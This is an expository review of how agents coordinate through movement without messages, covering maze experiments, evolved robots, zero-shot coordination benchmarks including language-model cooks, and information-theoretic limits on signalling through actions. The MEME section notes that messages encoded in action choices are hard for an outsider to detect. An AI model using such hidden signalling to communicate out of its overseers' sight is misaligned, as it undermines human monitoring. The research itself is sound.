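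The advantage over no coordination is statistically clear, but without coordination the helper moved essentially at random. The seeker presumably kept making detours that this helper ignored, which used up part of its 300 or 600 steps. A helper could also do better than chance without knowing the code. In the earlier example, the token came from below and made its detour to the left, so the seeker can evidently move down and left by itself. It must want either "up" or "right", and a helper that guessed between the two would be correct half the time. An experiment with such a helper would show how much of the gain came from the code and how much from just watching the seeker's moves.

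### False walls in the seeker's memory

Whenever the helper makes an unexpected move, the seeker records a wall. Chen and colleagues compared these records with the helper's real walls.

| | 9 × 9, no coordination | 9 × 9, movement only | 12 × 12, no coordination | 12 × 12, movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls in memory | 23.3 | 11.8 | 40.4 | 12.2 |
| Share that were wrong | 32% | 14% | 44% | 17% |

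In the larger mazes, the seeker with a random helper remembered roughly 18 walls that didn't exist, while the seeker with a trained helper remembered only about two. The first seeker also remembered more real walls, about 22 against 10, because it got so many unexpected moves that some of its conclusions were bound to be right. The error rate matters more than the number of walls remembered, because each false wall rules out a crossing that the team could have used.

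These mistakes can last a long time because the seeker kept its memory from one trial to the next. Its planner stops if the remembered walls leave no route to the treasure, so a single misreading in an early trial might have blocked the only route in every later trial. This could explain some of the configurations in which the movement-only team nearly always failed. It doesn't explain the failures with direct messages, because the helper can't misread a request in that case.

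The seeker could protect itself by treating a wall as likely instead of certain. Suppose a wall on the helper's side blocks a third of the moves that the seeker asks for, and the helper misreads one request in ten. The probability of an unexpected move is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 0.4, and the probability that a wall caused it is 0.333 / 0.4, or about 83%. If the seeker asks for the same move again and the helper again makes a different one, the probability of a wall rises to 98%. The second request should use a different detour, because an automaton that gets a sequence wrong once will get it wrong every time.

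### What the agents shared before the game

The helper in these experiments can tell that a detour is a request because an efficient seeker wouldn't otherwise make the extra moves. But it doesn't work out for itself which direction a particular detour stands for, because the designers fixed that convention in advance. The helper's automata apply to other mazes only as long as the seeker keeps to the convention. If the seeker used a different one, the helper would notice the detours but misread them.

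The helper also needed explicit communication to learn the convention. Each "yes" or "no" from the seeker carries up to one bit, and the helper needed many of them before it could play without them. If two software agents have a connection good enough for this, a designer could use it to copy the code from one to the other, giving the helper perfect automata instead of ones that score 0.58.

Training with yes-or-no feedback makes more sense when nobody can write down the code. A person may ask for help in consistent ways and be able to tell a robot whether it guessed right, but not be able to list those habits as rules. Two machines may also have a good communication link in the workshop but none in the mine where they will work. However, people are less consistent than the seeker in these tests, and Chen and colleagues leave adapting the method to human behaviour for future work.

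### Two versions with open communication

An earlier study of the same game let the players talk. Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, recruited 150 people online to play with another person, a software agent that could exchange messages, or a mute agent. Each player made one move per turn, and only one of them could see the treasure. The talking agent used GPT-3.5, an old language model, to sort each message into one of nine categories, such as "right", "refuse" or "question", and used the category to choose its next move.

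Teams with the talking agent needed fewer turns than teams with the mute agent in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was significant. In the fifth round, a long wall cut the treasure off completely. Pairs of people did much better there than either kind of human-agent team, probably because the agents could discuss only one move at a time and the round required a longer plan.

The mute agent had no code of detours, so this study shows that messages are better than silence but not that they are better than signalling through movement. Most of what the talking agent could express was also quite limited, such as a request for a single move, which is what a detour conveys. Messages also let the agent refuse a request and give a reason. When it explained that a wall was in the way, its partner could tell a wall from a misunderstanding, which the silent seeker can't do. The agent's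 record of its partner's walls still contained some that didn't exist, which the researchers attributed to human error or misinterpreted messages.

The talking agent sent about 18 messages per round, twice as many as its human partner. An agent that can send messages may not need to send so many. On a different maze task, *IG-MCTS* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduced communication by more than 97% compared with steering a robot remotely or giving it instructions.

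Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, let both players know where the treasure was and make several moves per turn. A player could also mark squares on the board to show its plan for several steps ahead, so the agent had to infer only its partner's walls from movement, not the partner's intent. Eighteen people played 54 games in total with each type of agent. The agent that used plans of several steps succeeded in ten more games than a simple rule-based agent (18.52 percentage points) and three more than an agent that used only the next step (5.56 points). The three-game difference could easily be chance.

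| | Detours | Dialogue | Marked squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows where the treasure is | Seeker only | One player, varying by round | Both players |
| How a request reaches the partner | Extra moves | Written messages | Squares marked on the board |
| Who played in the main test | Two programs | People with people or programs | People with programs |
| Main measure | Success within 300 or 600 steps | Turns and time per round | Success rate and steps |

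Because of these differences, the figures can't be compared directly. In simulations of the game with marked squares, for example, success rates ran from 88% to over 99%, depending on the agent, but those teams had up to 1,000 steps to finish, and neither player had to guess where the other was going. The 9-point gap between that 99% and the 90% for detours therefore doesn't show how much silence lowers the success rate. The dialogue study doesn't show this either, because it measured how quickly teams finished and not how often they succeeded. Only the detour experiment changed how the request reached the helper while keeping the mazes, the step limits and the seeker's planner the same. The differences it found between detours and direct messages, 3.9 points in the smaller mazes and 7.5 in the larger ones, are therefore the best available estimate of the effect of silence in this game.

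## Signals that arise in training, and partners who never trained together

Chen and colleagues gave the detours in the maze game their meaning. Movements can also acquire meaning without a designer if the agents succeed or fail together and their behaviour changes in response to the results.

### Robots that evolved a dance

Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, evolved simulated robots that had to travel 25 centimetres in pairs within ten seconds, without colliding or losing each other. Each robot was a small cylinder with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that reached just under 5 centimetres. Because of their round shape, neither robot could sense which way the other was facing. One had to lead and the other follow, but a leader that drove off would soon be out of range.

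A small neural network controlled each robot. Quinn started with 180 random networks, tested each one with 90 different partners, and gave both robots in a pair the same score. He then created the next generation from the higher-scoring networks. After 2,000 generations, 27 of the 30 runs had produced robots with nearly perfect scores.

In the run that Quinn analysed in detail, all the robots ended up with the same kind of network, so none was inherently a leader. Both robots in a pair begin by turning anticlockwise. The first robot to face its partner moves close to it and rocks back and forth. When the partner has finished turning, it backs away and the first robot follows. Quinn traced this behaviour to two sensors. A robot reverses if the sensor by its left wheel gives its highest reading for three time steps in a row, because the other robot is very close. It moves forward if its front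 sensor detects the other robot before that happens.

It is not obvious how such a system could start, since a signal is useless until another agent responds to it, and no agent can respond until there is a signal. Quinn's records show how one evolved. The early robots drove straight ahead. Between generations 50 and 100 they became better at avoiding collisions, and robots that met head-on got stuck, edging forward and backing off. Around generation 110, some robots began to reverse when a partner stayed close for long enough. The partner, no longer blocked, drove forward and followed them. Staying close had been a by-product of collision avoidance, but now it triggered a useful response, and later generations evolved ways to trigger that response more often. For about 260 generations the population contained separate leader and follower types, before a single type that could take either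 role replaced them.

Arranz, Noble and Silverman repeated the experiment in *The origins of communication revisited*, using different sensors and simple if-then rules in place of neural networks. Nearly the same dance evolved, so it doesn't depend on the details of Quinn's robots. But they doubted that the dance was communication. They compared it to a driver who comes to collect a friend, finds nobody outside and circles the block. The friend sees the car go by and comes out. The two have coordinated, but the driver circled only because there was nobody to pick up. Honking three times would be different, because its only purpose is to bring the friend out.

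Arranz and colleagues looked for evidence that evolution had exaggerated the rocking movement to make it clearer. They found it in a few runs, where one step forward and one step back became two of each, but these runs didn't have the best overall scores. They concluded that the dance was "at best a borderline case of true signalling". Requiring exaggeration is a strict test, because a movement that already works doesn't have to become larger. If a signal is any movement that persists because of the response it gets, Quinn's robots probably qualify, since their later generations evolved to trigger the response more often.

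### How training creates a code

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward, can create a code in a similar way. Suppose a mover knows whether its partner should press a red or blue button, and both get a point if the partner presses the correct one. The buttons are in the partner's room, so the mover can't get closer to either. The partner can see the mover step left or right.

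Early in training, the steps are nearly random. Suppose that, by chance, the mover steps left 55% of the time when the answer is red and 45% of the time when it is blue. A partner that presses red after a left step and blue after a right step will be correct 55% of the time instead of 50%, so training reinforces that habit. The mover then gets more reward by stepping left whenever the answer is red, which strengthens the partner's habit. Eventually the pair scores 100%. If the mover had happened to favour left steps for blue instead, "left" would have come to mean blue.

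### Three pursuers and a faster evader

In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) trained three pursuers to catch an evader that was often faster than they were. Each pursuer saw where everyone was, chose a direction and moved at full speed. The evader followed a fixed rule that sent it towards the widest gap between pursuers, giving more weight to nearby pursuers. The edges of the playing area joined up, so an agent leaving on the right came back on the left, which prevented a faster evader from running away for ever.

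The pursuers had no message channel, and each learned separately. They earned 50 points for a capture and lost 0.1 points for every step without one. Slow pursuers moving at random would have had almost no captures to learn from, so Grupen and colleagues made the task easy at first, starting the pursuers at 1.2 times the evader's speed and slowing them in stages to 0.4 times. Early on, the pursuers also gathered experience by running straight at the evader, which taught them to chase before they had to cooperate. When the researchers left out either part of this curriculum, the pursuers failed to learn the task.

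The researchers compared the trained team with three others. Pursuers that always ran straight at the evader stopped catching it once they were no faster than it was. Pursuers that went through the same training without seeing their teammates learned fixed roles, each approaching from its own angle every time. Both these pursuers and a hand-written strategy that used everyone's position to form a closing circle failed at 0.8 times the evader's speed and below. The trained team still caught the evader at half its speed. Its members also had preferred angles, but they adjusted them during the chase and sometimes moved away from the evader to keep the formation intact.

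Seeing teammates clearly helped, but a pursuer can use a teammate's position without the teammate signalling anything. For example, if one pursuer is blocking the north, another can go south.

### Influence or a common cause

To measure how much the pursuers influenced each other, Grupen and colleagues calculated the *mutual information* between one pursuer's action and a teammate's action at the next step. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

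I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) · log₂ [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) · P(b))]

This measure is zero if the two actions are independent. The trained team averaged up to 0.375 bits per step, and the other teams never averaged more than 0.15.

This measure doesn't distinguish influence from a shared cause. Suppose two pursuers watch only the evader, which turns left or right equally often. Each pursuer independently copies the evader's turn 90% of the time. They then turn the same way 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and their mutual information is 0.32 bits, although neither affects the other.

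Grupen and colleagues found that independent reactions can look like teamwork, which they call "phantom coordination". Pursuers that ran straight at the evader ignored their teammates, yet their score rose at low speeds. In one chase, they happened to form a triangle around the evader for 60 steps while it zigzagged in the middle.

Researchers can remove the effect of a shared cause by comparing only moments when the evader did the same thing. In the made-up example, the mutual information then drops to zero. This works only if the researchers have identified and recorded every shared cause.

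A more direct test is to change one agent's movement and see whether the other responds. But if a researcher makes pursuer A swerve, the evader may swerve too, and pursuer B may be reacting to the evader rather than to A. In a simulation, the researcher can avoid this by saving a moment from a chase, changing only where B sees A, and calculating what B would do next. If B chooses a different direction, it is responding to A. The false positions should come from other recorded chases, because a neural network may behave erratically when given inputs it never received in training.

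Even a clear response from B shows only that A's movement informs B, and a cue would do that too. To find out whether A is signalling, the researcher could continue A's training with a partner that can't see A. Steps that served only to inform should gradually disappear, because they no longer increase A's reward, while movements that A needs for the task should remain. The result is easiest to interpret in a task like the one with the buttons, where stepping left has no other use. In a chase, a partner that can't see A also hunts differently, and A may change its path for that reason alone.

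### Two codes that both work

A code that emerges in training is a convention, and separate training runs can produce opposite codes. Suppose that in the button task, "left" means red for one pair and blue for another. The table shows how often the observer presses the right button when researchers mix the pairs.

| | Observer from pair 1 | Observer from pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mover from pair 1 (left = red) | 100% | 0% |
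| Mover from pair 2 (left = blue) | 0% | 100% |

Training and testing an agent with the same partner, often a copy of itself, is called *self-play*. *Cross-play* tests agents from separate training runs together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formula for two pairs:

cross-play = ½ [score(mover 1, observer 2) + score(mover 2, observer 1)]

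Here, the agents score 100% in self-play and 0% in cross-play. The gap shows how much they rely on habits that only their training partners share. If a researcher trained many pairs, about half of the mixed teams would happen to share a code, so the average cross-play score would be about 50%. This is the same score as guessing, although no individual team would be guessing, so it helps to look at each team's score as well as the average.

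*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of training agents separately so that they can work together when they first meet. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine several companies building driverless cars. The companies may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on what the cars should do in particular situations.

### Ignoring arbitrary labels

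Hu and colleagues illustrate their method, *other-play*, with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 point with their own partner, but separately trained agents usually settle on different ones. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random score 0.11 on average. If they both pick the only lever with a different value, they score 0.9 every time.

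Other-play finds this solution by using the task's *symmetries*, which are ways to relabel its states and actions without changing the outcome. During training, the agent plays with a partner whose labels are shuffled by a randomly chosen symmetry. Training maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, and φ is the random relabelling.

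In the button task, swapping "left" and "right" is a symmetry. If training swaps them for one agent half the time, "left means red" is correct only half the time, so it earns no more reward than guessing. This keeps the agents from learning a false code, but the observer still lacks the information.

Now suppose the red button is on the left wall of the mover's own room and the blue one is on the right. A mirror image swaps the buttons along with the directions, so "step towards the button you mean" and "step away from the button you mean" both still work after the relabelling. Other-play will select the code that takes fewer steps, for example stepping towards the button if the mover has to go there anyway. If both take the same number of steps, separate training runs may still end up with opposite codes.

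The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance. Small differences in programming seem to matter less. Wolski and colleagues trained 22 versions of an other-play agent on the card game Yokai, varying details such as the network's design, and kept the 11 that played well enough with their own partners. Agents from separate runs of the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. One research team made all the versions, though, so they probably differed less than agents from competing companies would.

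### Meaning that follows from the task

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) addresses private codes by restricting how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. Its examples come from Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give a limited number of hints. Agents trained by self-play can learn codes unrelated to what a hint literally reveals, such as "hinting red means play the second card".

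In off-belief learning, the agent interprets past actions as if the partner had followed a fixed reference policy, such as acting at random. A random player's hint about a red card reveals only that the card is red. The agent learns to play as well as it can with this literal information. Its policy can then become the reference for a second level, and so on.

In a movement task, a first-level observer would assume the mover walks at random, so it would learn nothing about the mover's goal from its path. A first-level mover would expect this and take the most efficient route. A second-level observer would interpret the steps as those of an efficient mover, which is inverse planning. A third-level mover could anticipate this and exaggerate its path, as in legible movement. At each level the meaning comes from the task and the level below, so two companies that used the same starting point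 should arrive at much the same interpretation.

### Practice with varied partners

An agent can also prepare for unfamiliar partners by training with many different ones. *Fictitious co-play* first trains a collection of agents by self-play and saves earlier, less skilled versions of each. A new agent then learns to work with all of these agents, including the earlier versions.

Training with varied partners isn't enough for an observer to identify the code its next partner uses. If half of its training partners mean red by "left" and the other half mean blue, it can only guess in the first round. If it then learns whether the guess was right, it can follow its partner's code in later rounds. Over ten rounds, it would get 9.5 right on average, compared with five without that feedback.

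### Strangers in the kitchen

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that strangers can also fail to coordinate when their codes don't conflict. In one layout of the original *Overcooked* benchmark, where both cooks can see the whole kitchen, self-play agents scored 163 with their own partners and 59 with strangers. Starting training episodes from a wider range of situations raised the score with strangers to 140, although the agents still trained only with their own partners. Many of the earlier failures happened only because a stranger moved a little differently and put the agent in a situation it had never seen.

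They therefore designed new kitchens in which the cooks have to share information. In the two "Demo Cook" layouts, only one cook can see the recipe, and the cooks can't send each other messages. The other cook has to infer the recipe from what its partner does, especially which ingredients it puts in the pot. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues later tested language models in these kitchens (*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, 2026). Each model had up to two hours to write a program that controls the cooks. It could test the program only by pairing it with itself, but was told to prepare for unknown partners. Each model wrote six programs in separate sessions, with differently worded instructions. These programs then played together without further help from the model. In the table, a "stranger" is a partner from a separate run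 of the same method.

| How the cooks were made | Simple kitchen, own partner | Simple kitchen, stranger | Wide kitchen, own partner | Wide kitchen, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 | 36 | 195 | 40 |
| Self-play, varied starting situations | 170 | 112 | 192 | 60 |
| Other-play | 149 | 47 | 162 | 62 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22 | 1 | 45 | 13 |
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 198 | 197 | 202 | 193 |
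| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 | 213 | 211 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 | 212 | 203 |

Other-play helped a little. Fictitious co-play did badly even with its own partners, perhaps because the collection of training partners was too small. The programs performed almost as well with unfamiliar partners. This may be because the demonstration is also part of the task. In one of Claude Opus 5's programs, the cook who knows the recipe starts a dish to show the other what to make, and an onion in the pot suggests onion soup to any partner that understands the task. However, this evidence is more about handling objects than about the shape of a path.

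Two other kitchens offer no such demonstration, so the cooks must agree on a code during the game, using feedback on whether each dish was right. In these kitchens, self-play agents scored −81 and −30 with strangers, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 172 and 218. Another strong model, Claude Opus 5, wrote programs that scored 209 with their own partners in the larger kitchen but 120 with strangers. Programs by a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 8 and 4 with strangers.

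Two programs written by the same model aren't fully independent, because both reflect what the model learned in training about how a sensible cook would act. The benchmark may also have been described in the models' training data. The Claude models could name all six of its layouts, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, and its programs still beat all the older methods. Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together. In a new kitchen that Chirra and colleagues designed, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 66 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 31 for self-play agents.

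### Language models that choose each move

The programs show how well a model can prepare for a partner, but not how well it interprets a partner's behaviour as it happens. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested that second ability by having language models choose every action themselves in nine small games without messages, including one with two agents in a narrow tunnel. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, both now old, often failed in seven of the nine games, even when each played with a copy of itself.

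The researchers looked most closely at a game that uses a light instead of movement. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Without an agreed code, guessing from the light earns 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. But Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each model's written reasoning presented its own choice as the usual one.

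The models did worse when told that they were playing with an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, relying on a shared understanding that didn't exist. When both players were given the same written principles for coordination, they consistently chose the guaranteed 5 points. Newer models aren't always better at this game, as GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

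Few experiments have tested the newest language models in spatial games where they choose each step and cannot send messages. The tests with the light suggest that such experiments should include movements with no obvious meaning, because a model that understands why its partner puts an onion in a pot may still misinterpret a step to the left.

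## How much information movement can carry and what it costs

Once two agents share a code, the mover can put a message into any choice that doesn't affect how well it does its task. For example, if two routes are equally short, its choice between them can answer a yes-or-no question. The mover can send more by also making choices that are worse for the task. Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, sets limits on how much the partner can learn in either case and how much task performance the mover has to give up.

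### Coins and capacity

Suppose a mover reports a series of coin tosses, stepping left for heads and right for tails. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the entropy of each toss is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so reporting each toss takes a full step. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because the partner could guess most tosses correctly. With a good code, the mover could report a long run of these tosses in a little under half as many steps as tosses.

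Suppose the coin is fair but the partner misreads one step in ten. After seeing a step, the partner still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the toss, so the mutual information between the toss and what the partner saw is 0.53 bits.

*Capacity* is the highest mutual information per step that the mover can achieve by choosing how often to make each movement. Here it is 0.53 bits, reached when the mover goes left and right equally often. If the mover takes every step three times and the partner goes by the majority, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, but the speed also falls to a third of a bit per step, and further repetition would slow it towards zero. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that, at any speed below capacity, better codes can make the error rate as low as the agents like if they encode long enough messages.

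### Guessing wrong on purpose

*Online Matching Pennies* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2003) studies how much a player who knows the future can tell a partner through moves in the game. *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (Cuff and Zhao, 2011) describes the game with two players, Alice and Bob. In each round, they guess the result of a fair coin toss at the same moment and score a point only if both are right. Alice knows the whole sequence of results in advance. Bob knows none of it, but he sees each of her guesses after she makes it. They can agree on a strategy before the game.

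If Alice always guesses correctly, Bob learns how the past tosses landed, which doesn't help him guess the next one. He is right half the time, so the pair scores 50%.

*Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) gives a better strategy that divides the tosses into blocks of three. Suppose Bob already knows that the current block has more heads than tails. He guesses heads all three times. If one of the tosses is tails, the pair will lose that round whatever Alice does, so she can use her guess there as a signal. She guesses heads if the next block also has more heads, and tails if it has more tails. In the other two rounds she guesses heads, which is correct. If all three of her guesses were heads, Bob guesses heads throughout the next block, and otherwise he guesses tails, so he doesn't need to know which round carried the signal.

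Signaling loses points only when all three tosses are the same. Alice then has to signal in a round that Bob is going to get right, and half the time this means losing that round. All three tosses match in only a quarter of blocks, so the pair's average score is 17/24, or 70.8%.

Cuff and Zhao's theory gives the best possible score. Let X be the toss, A Alice's guess and B Bob's guess. When Bob sees only past guesses, a pattern of play is possible in the long run if

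H(A | X, B) ≥ I(X; B)

The right-hand side measures how much Bob's guess has to reflect the toss. The left-hand side measures how much freedom remains in Alice's guess once the toss and Bob's guess are fixed. She can use only that freedom to send him information about later tosses.

For a fair coin, the condition has a simpler form. Each round has four possible outcomes, because each player is either right or wrong, and the entropy of these four outcomes must be at least 1 bit. Let s be the probability that both are right. For a given s, entropy is highest when the other three outcomes are equally likely, so the best score satisfies

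H(s) + (1 − s) · log₂ 3 = 1

The solution is s ≈ 0.811. Cuff and Zhao give 0.82, but Finch's more precise value is 0.8107. The table shows how often each outcome occurs under the best strategy.

| | Alice right | Alice wrong on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bob right | 81.1% | 6.3% |
| Bob wrong | 6.3% | 6.3% |

Alice guesses wrong in about one round in eight, and half of those wrong guesses make no difference because Bob is wrong too. In return, Bob is right 87% of the time instead of 50%.

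The players need long blocks to get close to this score. They prepare a list of possible guess sequences for Bob, and Alice uses her guesses in one block to tell him which sequence to use in the next. In the original game, Bob also sees how each toss landed. Cuff and Zhao show that hiding the results from him doesn't lower the best score, although the strategy has to change.

### What each player knows, and when

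The achievable score depends on timing. If Bob could see all of Alice's guesses before making any of his own, the condition would be H(A) ≥ I(X; A, B), and the pair could score 100% because Alice would always guess correctly and Bob would copy her. If Alice instead learned each result only just before guessing it, Bob couldn't learn anything about the next toss from her past guesses, and the score would fall back to 50%.

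Most movers have less to convey than Alice, who has a new bit to convey in every round. A robot heading for one of four doors has only 2 bits to convey in the whole trip. The game is a better model of a mover that can see conditions changing ahead, such as an agent carrying the front of a load over rough ground.

Finch also describes a version in which each player knows half of the answer. The result of each round is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Alice knows in advance whether it is odd or even, and Bob knows whether it is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Without signalling, they can both be right in half the rounds. Alice guesses 1 for odd and 4 for even, and Bob guesses 1 for low and 4 for high, so both are right whenever the result is 1 or 4.

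The players do better by giving up one round in three. A guess has four possible values, so it can carry 2 bits, enough for each player to reveal its half of the next two results. They are then certain to win both of those rounds, and their average score is 68.8%. The best possible average is 73.4%.

*Coordination in Distributed Networks via Coded Actions with Application to Power Control* (Larrousse, Lasaulce and Bloch, 2015) applies the same theory to radio transmitters that interfere with each other. In the system it analyses, one transmitter knows how good the radio channels will be and encodes this in its power levels. The other observes those levels and adjusts its own. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Neyman, Gossner and Hernandez, 2006) studies repeated games in which the better-informed player can also communicate directly, but at a cost or within a limit.

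### When the partner sees every action

Alice's guesses affect the score but not what she can do next. A robot's movements also change its position, so a step that sends a message now may make the rest of its task harder. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2022) studies this problem using *Markov coding games*. The mover receives a message unrelated to its task, then carries out the task in a Markov decision process. The observer sees every state and action and guesses the message. Both earn the reward from the task, plus a bonus if the guess is right.

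The observer sees the actions directly, so no information is lost and the problem becomes one of compression. The mover gives each possible message its own sequence of actions and tries to keep the lost reward small, much as a file compression program gives each possible file its own string of symbols and is designed to keep the strings short.

In the paper's smallest example, the mover has one of two equally likely messages to convey and can choose between three actions worth 4, 3 and 0 points. If the mover always takes the 4-point action, the observer has to guess, and the team earns 4 points plus half the bonus on average. If the mover takes the 4-point action for one message and the 3-point action for the other, the team earns an average of 3.5 points plus the whole bonus. So signalling is worthwhile if the bonus is more than 1 point. But agents that learn by trial and error may get stuck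 on the 4-point action because, as with Quinn's robots, a signal is useless until the partner responds to it.

Sokota and colleagues' method, MEME, avoids this problem by working in two stages. It first finds a policy that earns a high reward but is as random as possible, since several actions are often about equally good. It then uses the message, instead of chance, to select the action. Suppose the policy is to go left half the time and right half the time, and there are two equally likely messages. The mover goes left for one message and right for the other. Averaged over messages, it still goes each way half the time, so it earns the same reward, but the observer learns 1 bit. The observer can decode the choice because it knows the policy and the rule for matching messages to actions.

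This also makes the message hard to detect, because someone who doesn't know the message sees the same mixture of actions as if there were no message.

Sokota and colleagues first tested MEME on a 4 × 4 grid, where the mover had to get from one corner to the opposite one within 8 steps. Only 20 routes take the minimum of 6 steps, but another 296 take 8 steps without bumping into a wall. With these 316 routes, the mover can send any of 128 messages, or 7 bits, without losing any reward. MEME achieved optimal or nearly optimal results with 128 messages. A mover trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and paired with a perfect observer conveyed the right message only slightly more than half the time.

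They then used MEME to send small black-and-white pictures. The pictures were 16 × 16 pixels (256 bits) in Cartpole, a game in which the player moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and 22 × 22 pixels (484 bits) in the video game Pong. At suitable settings, every pixel arrived correctly, and the mover earned the maximum reward in Cartpole and the maximum or nearly the maximum in Pong. Players choose many actions in these games, and most single choices make little difference to the result.

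When the game replaced 5% of the mover's actions with random ones, the Cartpole player still got the maximum score, but some pixels in the picture were wrong. In Pong, the picture arrived intact, but the player won only about 80% of its games. When half the actions were random, both the play and the pictures were poor.

### When the partner sees only the results

A partner often can't see the action itself. It may see a robot stay where it is without knowing whether the robot tried to move and slipped. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, treat this as a noisy channel. The mover's action goes in, and the next state, which the observer sees, comes out. They prove that the capacity is

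C = max I(action; next state | current state)

where the maximum is over all policies that pick an action, possibly at random, from the current state alone. The mover's choice has to depend on the message too, of course, but taking the earlier history into account can't raise the capacity.

In one of their test games, a wheel has three regions, worth 5, 0 and −5 points. The mover spins it clockwise or anticlockwise, and the pointer moves to the next region in that direction with probability 0.8 or stays put with probability 0.2. If the pointer moves, the observer can tell which way the mover spun the wheel, and if it stays put, the observer learns nothing. A mover that picks both directions equally often therefore sends 0.8 bits per spin, which is the capacity.

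But that mover spends a third of its time in each region and averages 0 points. To earn the most, it should go back and forth between the regions worth 5 and 0, which averages 2.5 points per spin. The observer can then predict every spin, so it learns nothing. Wu and colleagues show how to calculate the capacity for any required reward. For the wheel, their formula gives these limits:

| Average points per spin | Share of best reward | Most bits per spin |
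|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 100% | 0 |
| 2.25 | 90% | 0.21 |
| 2.00 | 80% | 0.35 |
| 1.25 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Capacity rises fastest when the mover first starts giving up reward. Giving up a tenth of the reward yields about a quarter of the full capacity, while giving up the last half adds only 0.17 bits. The early gain is large because an occasional departure from an otherwise predictable routine is very informative. The observer learns both that the mover departed and when.

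### A learned code

These limits don't specify which action an agent should take for each message, so Wu and colleagues built Act2Comm, a system of neural networks that learns a code. An encoder turns the message into a plan that gives the action for each state at each step, and a decoder works out the message from the states that follow. Training penalises decoding errors and departures from a policy that earns a high reward. With enough weight on the second penalty, the encoder followed that policy regardless of the message, and the decoder got half the bits wrong, as it would by guessing.

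In tests on the wheel with 12-bit messages, 1.2% of bits were wrong at a rate of one bit every two spins. The error rate fell to 0.1% at one bit every three spins and 0.003% at one every five. All three signaling rates are below the capacity of 0.8 bits per spin, so the errors are avoidable. If the mover ignored its score, it could repeat each spin until the pointer moved, then go on to the next bit. With 24 spins for 12 bits, this code would get less than 0.01% of the bits wrong.

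In a second game, the mover slides a board left and right to catch falling balls. It gains 5 points for each catch and loses 5 for each miss. A new ball appears every three steps, so perfect play earns about 1.67 points per step. When the board always moved as intended, Act2Comm sent one bit every five steps without error and earned 1.5 points per step, which means it missed one ball in 20. When the researchers accepted one wrong bit in 10,000, it earned 1.6 points per step and missed one ball in 50.

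The mover doesn't have to miss any balls to send messages at this rate. The board needs at most two moves to reach a ball but has three steps for each one, so it could send one bit every three steps, by staying put or moving on the spare step, and still catch every ball. Act2Comm's results therefore show what this training method achieved, but they overstate how many balls the mover has to miss to send the message. A learned code is more useful in games without such an obvious solution.

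Signalling hurt performance much more in a third game, where a robot collected goods on a 4 × 4 grid and sometimes took an extra step by accident. To send one bit every five steps without error, the robot had to give up 40% of its average reward, which fell from 0.753 to 0.45.

Act2Comm lost almost no reward when the policy it had to imitate was already random. On the wheel, the target policy chose between the two directions with odds of 70 to 30, and Act2Comm sent one bit every five spins with about 0.3% of bits wrong. As with MEME, the message determined choices that would otherwise have been left to chance.

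### Steering and signalling with the same push

Many machines can adjust how hard they push by small amounts, rather than choosing from a short list of actions. Control theorists have known since 1968 that such a push can usefully move an object and convey information at the same time. That year, Hans Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* described two controllers that have to bring an object to position zero. The first controller sees exactly where the object is, but is penalized for every push. The second sees the position only imprecisely, but can push without penalty.

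The problem is linear, its randomness is normally distributed, and its cost depends on squared distances. With a single controller, the best rule is also linear, so the push is proportional to the measured position. Witsenhausen showed that with two controllers, nonlinear rules can do better. Suppose the object's starting position has a standard deviation of 5 metres around zero, the second controller's measurement is off by about 1 metre, and the first controller's cost is 0.04 times the square of the distance it pushes. The best pair of linear rules has an average cost of 0.96. If the first controller instead pushes the object to exactly +5 or −5, whichever is nearer, the second can easily tell which position it is in and knows exactly how far to push. This lowers the average cost to 0.40. The first push does little to bring the object closer to zero, and helps mainly by making its position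 easy for the second controller to identify.

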